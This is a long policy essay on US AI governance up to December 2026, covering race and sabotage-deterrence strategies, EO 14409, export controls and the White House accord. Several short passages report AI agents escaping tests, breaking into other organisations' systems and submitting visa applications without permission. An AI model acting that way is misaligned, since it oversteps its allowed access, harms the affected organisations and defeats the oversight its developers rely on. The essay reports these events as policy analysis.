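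In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that AI that automates AI research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming military advantage. He compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. He thought superintelligence might even let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

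If so, a treaty would be unstable, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage. Cold War arms control was more stable because it left each side with thousands of warheads, so secretly adding a few more gained little. Aschenbrenner concluded that only a large American lead could make the transition safe. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months to check that it could control its systems, but with a two-month lead it could not. He proposed that once the United States was clearly winning, it should offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI if China accepted safety rules.

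Like Jake Sullivan's case for a large lead, this argument works only if pursuing the lead does not make the rivalry much more bitter. Aschenbrenner largely ignored that condition and described the race as a fight for the free world's survival.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman pressed this point in their paper "The Manhattan Trap". According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they used game theory to argue that such a race would raise the risks of war, loss of control and damage to democracy. If superintelligence would let America disarm China, China has a strong reason to attack first. Aschenbrenner had written in a footnote that countries would have a big incentive to disable each other's computing clusters, and he hoped the offer of a deal would prevent this. But China would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce once America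 had won.

He gave less attention to stopping AI development. In his last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he dismissed an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way", arguing that its supporters ignored the threat from authoritarian states. He was just as scornful of people who wanted to accelerate AI and denied its dangers. He called his own position "AGI realism". Its three principles were that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up".

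Lawfare objected that Aschenbrenner's dates rested on several "leaps of faith" about technological progress, and that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same forecast. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker's judgement that he was right about the scale of spending on AI, Chinese spying on AI companies and models that outperform people with doctorates. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, though Varun reports that it was still up 88.5% for the year.

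His political forecasts have done worse. In *The Project*, he predicted that the government would take charge and that the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach puts the expected date at 2027 or 2028, so this could still happen, but in December 2026 the laboratories were still separate, private and competing fiercely.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed using the danger of a first strike to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They recommended deterring rival states, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and competing with China in chips and military technology. The nonprofit's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, promoted the plan to policymakers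 as an approach to national security.

The argument about deterrence runs as follows:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other country. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals cannot rely on a promise that it would use the system peacefully.
3. They are able to damage the project, because data centres are large and hard to hide, most laboratories have weak security, and few companies can supply the chips.
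4. They therefore threaten sabotage, starting with secret interference in training and rising to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes.
5. Each country expects its project to fail if it tries for sole control, so it holds back and has a reason to accept inspections.

Hendrycks and his co-authors called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Safety advocates had discussed attacking data centres before. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that states would threaten such attacks anyway, to protect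 themselves.

A threat works only if the other side can tell what would trigger it. Hendrycks proposed fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as a red line. MIRI replied that automation increases gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line, and that foreign governments would struggle to detect it. The inspections in step 5 would help, but a country would need a credible threat to obtain them, and its threat might not be credible without them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes.

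Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a vague red line can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They also expected automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

A harder problem is that sabotage may only cause delay. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Suppose a finished project is worth *G* to a country, running it costs *c*, and sabotage destroys it with probability *p*. Trying is then worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *c* on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat of sabotage deters the country only if *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*G*. This threshold rises with *G*,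 which makes more valuable projects harder to deter. If success is worth ten times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time.

A threat to combine sabotage with further attacks, inflicting an additional loss of *L* on the country, would lower the required probability to (*G* − *c*)/(*G* + *L*), which is 45% when *G* and *L* are both ten times *c*. But such attacks could start a war. MIRI preferred to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see.

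Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence could be useful even if it did not stop a determined country, because defending against sabotage would take money and time. They added that critics who feared war were mostly describing the dangers of any race to superintelligence. That is partly fair, but their plan also discourages countries from protecting their AI projects too heavily, which has its own risks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage anyway, only the threat of missiles would remain.

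In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that the plan lacked the clear trigger that makes nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja said the comparison was misleading because sabotage is meant to prevent a threat, while nuclear retaliation follows an attack.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later separated whether countries will behave this way from whether they should. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but the plan can fail at several points even if each step is more likely than not.

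Researchers at RAND looked for less dangerous ways to stabilize the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposed mutual restraint and reassurance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommended making the country resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough, which would give it less reason to rush or to attack.

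The language of national security left advocates with opposite advice on how secure AI laboratories should be. Aschenbrenner wanted them as secure as a stealth bomber programme. Delaney observes that anyone who wants mutual sabotage to work should leave laboratories somewhat open to foreign spies and hackers.

### Which dangers fitted

The 2024 bill shows which dangers were easy to restate as threats to the nation.

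| Danger | Who would cause it | Treatment in the 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminals and hostile states | Compulsory test |
| Biological weapons | Terrorists and hostile states | Compulsory test |
| Theft of models | Foreign spies and criminals | Compulsory security standards |
| Loss of control | The AI system itself | No test of its own; the office could study new risks |
| Discrimination | Employers, landlords, lenders and agencies | None; the office could not require tests for it |
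| Concentration of power | Companies or the government | Only a hope that new rules would not keep out new firms |

The first three have a recognisable enemy and agencies that already work against it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) bases much of its case on such enemies, warning that Chinese parts in American data centres could hide tools for surveillance or sabotage. Discrimination usually has no foreign culprit, and Britain dropped bias from its institute's work when it replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name.

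Of the safety advocates' concerns, concentration of power fitted the language of national security worst, because the government itself might be the one concentrating power. Aschenbrenner warned that a Chinese dictator could use robots to make his rule permanent, yet he wanted Washington to take charge of the same technology. Dubach quotes his answer that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". That record is encouraging, but those checks depend partly on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders, and Aschenbrenner himself had warned that robots would not refuse them.

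Loss of control moved closer to mainstream security thinking in 2026. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a RAND strategy that aims both to secure American advantage and to "ensure humanity's survival with agency". By November, the military news site Defense One was covering the risk of a runaway loop in AI research (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). But *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (McDermott, 2026) reports that official testing under EO 14409 was still about cyber abilities.

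### The dispute among advocates

Supporters of the new language could argue that it brought safety to the attention of people who would never have read a paper on AI alignment. Schmidt, who had spent years warning Congress about China, now put his name to a proposal for restraining the race. Critics feared that the same language would make restraint harder. Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when an issue is presented as a threat to survival, which can justify measures that normal politics would not allow. Those measures tend to be secrecy and weapons when the threat is to the nation, but they can include joint limits when it is to humanity, as with the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

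Secrecy has some justification, since publishing a test for biological weapons could teach people how to make them. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Internet Governance Project reported complaints that the classified tests under EO 14409 came with no written standards and no right of appeal. A company could not easily show that the government had misjudged its model, and the public could not tell if officials had let a dangerous one through.

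Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) raises another objection, from the left. It argues that the story of a struggle with China protects technology companies from democratic control. Advocates who repeat that story to win support for a safety rule may also be helping companies that oppose all regulation.

Some advocates also worried that talk of catastrophe would distract people from discrimination and other existing harms. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments did not compare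 the words "safety" and "national security". They also measured only the public's concerns, and legislators can still drop a harm that voters care about, as the sponsors of the 2024 bill did.

### A conservative case that does not depend on China

Other conservatives reached similar conclusions out of concern for workers, children and human dignity. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, who had responded to DeepSeek with a bill to ban AI trade with China, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the largest models would have to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for releasing them without it. The programme would examine loss of control and deceptive behaviour by AI, as well as threats to civil liberties, competition and jobs. The proposal covered most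 of what the 2024 bill had left out.

A year later Hawley chaired a hearing at which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, spoke directly about losing control. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He said humans would then be like the board of a company whose employees were all AI systems, and would rely on those systems to explain what was going on.

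Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, went further than Hawley. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders friendly to Trump, had written to the president in May 2025. They welcomed AI that cures disease but opposed uncontrollable autonomous machines smarter than people. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, campaigned in 2025 against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, partly because states were trying to protect children from chatbots.

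People who object to superintelligence on moral grounds do not want America to win the race to build it, so they are less persuaded by the argument that America must beat China. They still have to explain what America should do if China builds it, which a domestic ban does not address.

Republican legislators also gave safety measures patriotic names. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee called her bill the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the bill's text also includes promises to protect children and "stop censorship". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, worked with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft Great American AI Act. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary* includes definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The Washington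 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

### What voters say

Republican voters were less hostile to the word "safety" than Republican officials were. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, Schmidt's think tank. It asked whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, and 9% chose speed.

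The question included a tradeoff, so the answers are more informative than if people had only been asked whether they like safety. But the question did not mention that China might get ahead, and it combined AI safety with data security, which is popular for other reasons. A large majority in the same survey also thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Other polls had similar results. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe. The institute campaigns for that position, which is a reason to treat its figure more cautiously than Gallup's or Pew's.

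## Government testing of frontier models, from 2023 to 2026

By spring 2025, when Gallup found that most Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety, Trump had already dropped the only legal duty that Biden's AI order had placed on developers of frontier models. By December 2026, his administration was examining such models before release. It had also barred foreigners from using two of them and persuaded six companies to promise to hire outside auditors.

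### What Trump inherited

Biden based the reporting duty in EO 14110 on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. A company that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. Companies could release a model without waiting for a response. Few if any models on sale by January 2025 had crossed the threshold. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

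The government did its own testing under agreements with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic promised NIST, the AI Safety Institute's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

Trump ended the reporting duty on his first day back in office by signing EO 14148, which revoked EO 14110 and dozens of Biden's other measures. The testing agreements did not depend on EO 14110, so they survived.

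When the institute became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The renamed office still worked with American companies on cyber and biological risks. It also began to examine foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier than American models to trick into following malicious instructions.

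On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The same article claims that the Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" from the Biden administration. That is an exaggeration, because the institute's testing had continued and now covered more companies than it had under Biden.

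CAISI's position was still weak. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that CAISI was told to take down its announcement soon after it went up, while the White House was working on a new AI order. Trump signed the order four weeks later, and it did not mention CAISI.

### Mythos and the cancelled signing

The White House wanted an order because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities in the main operating systems and web browsers. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no repair exists when an attacker first uses it. Criminals could use such a model to break into systems, while defenders could use it to find and fix the flaws first, so Anthropic kept it from the public and gave early access to selected organisations.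 By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities.

Mythos put the administration in an awkward position. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic two months earlier by declaring it a "supply chain risk", but White House officials were now writing guidance that would let agencies use the company's models.

Trump's advisers disagreed about how to respond. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, relays a Politico report that described three factions:

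- David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March, wanted as little interference with innovation as possible.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, in case foreign adversaries turned them into weapons.
- White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily.

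Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft of the order would have required it, but by mid-May the text provided only for voluntary access, 90 days before release.

Trump was to sign it on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks had telephoned the president that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead.

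Trump gave much the same reason in public. He said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China. He thought the order "could have been a blocker". Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov/FCW for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave another explanation, that several chief executives could not attend. Both explanations may be true, but Trump's matches what Sacks had reportedly just told him.

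Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that Trump's policy would not go beyond voluntary measures, but it soon did. They also warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach, and this prediction proved more accurate.

According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Wiles and Bessent revived the order in less than two weeks, working with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Executives at several of the largest companies helped by telling officials that their models would only become more powerful, so the White House could not put off a decision forever. On the evening of 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by telephone, Trump approved a version with a 30-day window. He signed it the next day.

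### How EO 14409 works

Little else changed between the drafts. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to the one that had leaked in May. Most of it tells agencies to protect their own computers. The part about frontier models works in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency write a classified test of a model's cyber abilities and set a threshold.
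2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access to this "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

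In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. WIRED and other outlets instead describe them as coming before a public release.

The threshold is based on a model's abilities, whereas Biden's was based on computing power, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. An ability test can catch a small model that is very good at hacking, but because the order covers only cyber abilities, it can miss one that is bad at hacking and good at designing a biological virus. The criteria are also secret, so developers may not know in advance whether their models meet them, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out. The firm added that foreign developers might hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency.

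The shorter window made reviews easier to staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have about six models to examine at any one time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

Trump wrote in his AI executive order that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, which means only that agencies cannot cite that section as their authority for one. They kept whatever powers other laws gave them, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* overstates the restriction by reporting that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing.

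### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5, the company's most advanced public model, or the related Claude Mythos 5. Export law allows this even inside the United States, because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the government's action unprecedented.

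Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that technology will reach people who should not have it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Lutnick also wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), a looser sense of the word than AI researchers use.

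A company had lost permission to offer a product to foreigners and regained it after accepting conditions. This is how a licence works, although no official described the process in general as licensing.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said it was doing so at the government's request, which had not required a letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the announcement with the words "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release by 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing supports this, but OpenAI might have agreed without the threat, since it had welcomed EO 14409 and needed good relations with the government.

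### A framework that nobody published

Officials had until 1 August to work out the details of the voluntary reviews. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline, but refused to publish the details. The order required secrecy only for the test and its threshold. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) argued that the White House did not have to share a document widely just because it was unclassified.

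Some of the framework's contents leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, although someone familiar with the briefing said it defined neither condition clearly. Officials wanted companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. The government would keep each submitted model in a secure environment, log all access to it and limit its use by the company's own staff.

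The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This spares smaller companies a review, but some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. The gap is also strange from a security point of view, because a review before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall afterwards.

The reviews also begin only when a model is nearly finished, so they cannot prevent accidents that happen before then. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing an unreleased model.

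### The accord, the task force and the auditors

Other companies soon reported accidents too. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed one. On 29 September Trump and six companies responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

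The accord covers more dangers than EO 14409. It adds biological and chemical threats, and asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways, a danger that comes from the model itself rather than from a criminal or a foreign spy.

The accord created no new legal duty, though the signatories accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown that month, said it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign.

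Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate government work on AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no budget or legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But its members have plenty of authority in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chairman, also runs the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests.

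The new body includes members of the old factions. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its members. Another vice chairman is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, whom Curi places with Sacks among those wary of slowing development. In May, Michael's superior, Hegseth, reportedly led the faction that wanted tighter restrictions, so the factions do not divide by department.

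The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael was to build a system for companies to report breaches and hacks.

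The task force also ordered a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Sacks, one of the strongest opponents of regulation, has co-chaired the advisers' council since March, so he will help to oversee the report.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The White House described the internal teams' task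 as monitoring "model safety", although Trump had avoided the word "safety" in EO 14409.

### What Trump said meanwhile

The president's remarks changed from month to month. The Associated Press quoted him on 14 September, Reuters in early November and Bloomberg on 19 November. The table compares these remarks and his earlier ones with what his administration was doing.

| Date in 2026 | Trump's words | The administration's acts |
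|---|---|---|
| 21 May | The order "could have been a blocker" | Cancelled the signing; Trump signed a version with a shorter review on 2 June |
| 14 September | Fears that AI will destroy humanity are a "hoax" | Reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before its release |
| 29 September | The accord is "morally binding" | Signed the accord with six companies |
| Early November | "I don't mind guardrails", if they do not leave America far behind China | The task force was working on its recommendations |
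| 19 November | "We oppose any form of robust regulation" | Published deadlines for auditors two weeks later |

Trump's remarks conflict less than they seem to. He consistently objected to new laws and to anything that might end America's lead, but he accepted checks that companies had agreed to. He used the word "hoax" about human extinction, while most of his administration's measures deal with hacking. The June restriction is an exception, because it was compulsory and took an American company's best models off the market.

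Trump's statements nevertheless did not reliably predict what his administration would do. His statement of 21 May gave little reason to expect an order 12 days later, and even less to expect the letter to Anthropic. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios in June that the administration's policy was less predictable because it was ready to change course whenever the president's views shifted.

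### Biden's system and Trump's

| Measure | Who does what | Force | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under Biden** | | | |
| EO 14110, 2023 | Developers of the largest models report plans, security and test results | Legal duty, until January 2025 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves |
| Testing agreements, 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic give NIST access to new models | Voluntary | National security and public safety |
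| **Under Trump** | | | |
| EO 14409, June 2026 | Developers let the government examine a model for up to 30 days | Voluntary | Cyberattacks |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Anthropic needed a licence before foreigners could use two models | Legal order, lifted after 18 days | Powerful technology reaching the wrong people |
| Accord, September 2026 | Six companies set up controls, hire auditors and report to their boards | Voluntary | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack unprompted |
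| Incident reports, October 2026 | Companies tell the task force about breaches and hacks | A demand, with no new law | Accidents and misuse |

Developers had fewer standing legal duties under Trump, because nothing replaced the reports that Biden had required. But the government used its powers more. Trump's officials used an export law to make a company cut off access to a model. Biden could have used the same law, but he never forced a company to do this.

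The Congressional Research Service notes that EO 14409 relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the new clearinghouse meant to coordinate software repairs. The Tech Force, through which Trump wanted to recruit more cybersecurity specialists, had hired only ten people by late May.

Companies' conduct changed most. OpenAI delayed a launch, Anthropic accepted conditions for its models' return, and by October officials had reviewed leading models from both companies and Google. On that evidence, the government had more influence over the release of frontier models in 2026 than in 2023. But it focused much less on discrimination, which EO 14110 had also covered, and it relied on requests that a later official could drop without changing any rule.

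### Too arbitrary or too weak

Critics on the left and the right have called the new system arbitrary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who disliked Biden's order, told Nolan that Trump's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" was likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome". The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, also calls it de facto licensing. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president decides alone and in secret. Officials could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. No evidence suggests that they have done this, but voters could not find out because the list of partners is unpublished.

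Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency, where outsiders could question it.

Other critics think the system is too weak. The law firm Jones Walker argues that EO 14409 looks like oversight but lacks "the ability to say no". It treats the cut in review time from 90 days to 30 as proof that the administration saw the review as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard. The firm is probably right about the motive, since companies had complained about the delay, but a shorter review is not necessarily worse. The Congressional Research Service identifies more practical weaknesses: developers can decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the dangers.

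Both complaints describe a system with few rules. An official who wants to stop a model can use export controls without having to explain the decision. If no official acts, a company can release a dangerous model without showing it to anyone first. The Center for American Progress proposes to fix both problems with a law that would let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

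The administration defends its approach as cooperation. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called EO 14409 a "common-sense" way to balance innovation and security while "cementing America's continued global dominance". Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* similarly describes the order as an attempt to see what models can do without having to approve them. Scott Kupor's objection that fixed rules soon go out of date has some merit, because Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a poor measure of a model's skill at hacking. But Congress could tell an agency to update the threshold, and the rest of the framework would not have to be secret.

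Kupor's alternative, outside audits backed by securities law, leaves a gap because that law mainly protects investors. If a model broke into a hospital's computers, the developer's shareholders might sue over a fall in the share price, but the patients would have to rely on some other law. Securities law is also a weaker threat to a company that has not sold shares to the public, such as OpenAI. On the day of the accord, Altman said OpenAI would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

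## Rules on bias, federal use of AI and state laws

Federal agencies use AI to assess veterans' suicide risk, answer questions from the public and identify people from photographs. Trump's officials replaced most of Biden's system for frontier models but kept much of his system for these everyday uses. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out the rules in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) under Biden and *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) under Trump. Both memoranda bind agencies and affect private companies only as suppliers.

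### What OMB kept and what it cut

Under both memoranda, an agency must determine whether an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects people. If it is, the agency must take minimum precautions or stop using the system. In 2024 OMB distinguished "safety-impacting" systems, such as the controls of a dam, from "rights-impacting" ones, such as software that decides who gets a benefit. In 2025 it merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI.

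| | March 2024, under Biden | April 2025, under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Minimum practices | Nine for both categories, six more for rights-impacting systems | Seven |
| Systems that fall short | The agency must stop using them | The agency must stop using them |
| Waivers | From the agency's chief AI officer, with a public summary | From the agency's chief AI officer, with a public summary |
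| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

OMB reduced the fifteen practices to seven partly by combining several of them. Agencies must still test a system before they use it, assess its likely effects, get a review from someone who did not help build it, and monitor the results.

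The cuts matter most to people harmed by an AI system. Suppose an agency relies on AI to reject a claim for disability benefits. Under Biden's 2024 rules, the agency normally had to tell the claimant that AI had led to the decision and, where practicable, let the claimant choose a human alternative. Under the 2025 rules, the claimant can still ask for a person to review the decision. But OMB no longer requires the agency to mention the AI, so the claimant may not know there is an AI decision to challenge. The 2024 rules did have exceptions. For example, nobody could opt out of AI that an agency used only to detect fraud.

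OMB also made it easier to classify a system as not high-impact. Each memorandum lists uses that OMB presumes to have serious effects. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could exempt a listed system, after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. In 2025 OMB let other officials exempt systems by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. It also dropped elections, education, emotion detection and child custody from the list. A dropped use can still meet the general definition of high-impact AI, but an official now has to identify it as such.

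Both lists include the use of AI to block or hide protected speech. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order because he believed the government was using AI for censorship, but Biden's budget office treated using AI this way as a threat to people's rights.

Much of the system survived because it did not depend on Biden. A 2020 law that Trump signed required OMB to write such guidance, and the 2025 memorandum also relies on Trump's own EO 13960. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the texts and finds "a surprising degree of continuity". Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum and may be inclined to see its influence as lasting, but the passages the paper quotes side by side support the finding. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reaches a similar conclusion, though it wrongly presents the public disclosure of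 waivers as new.

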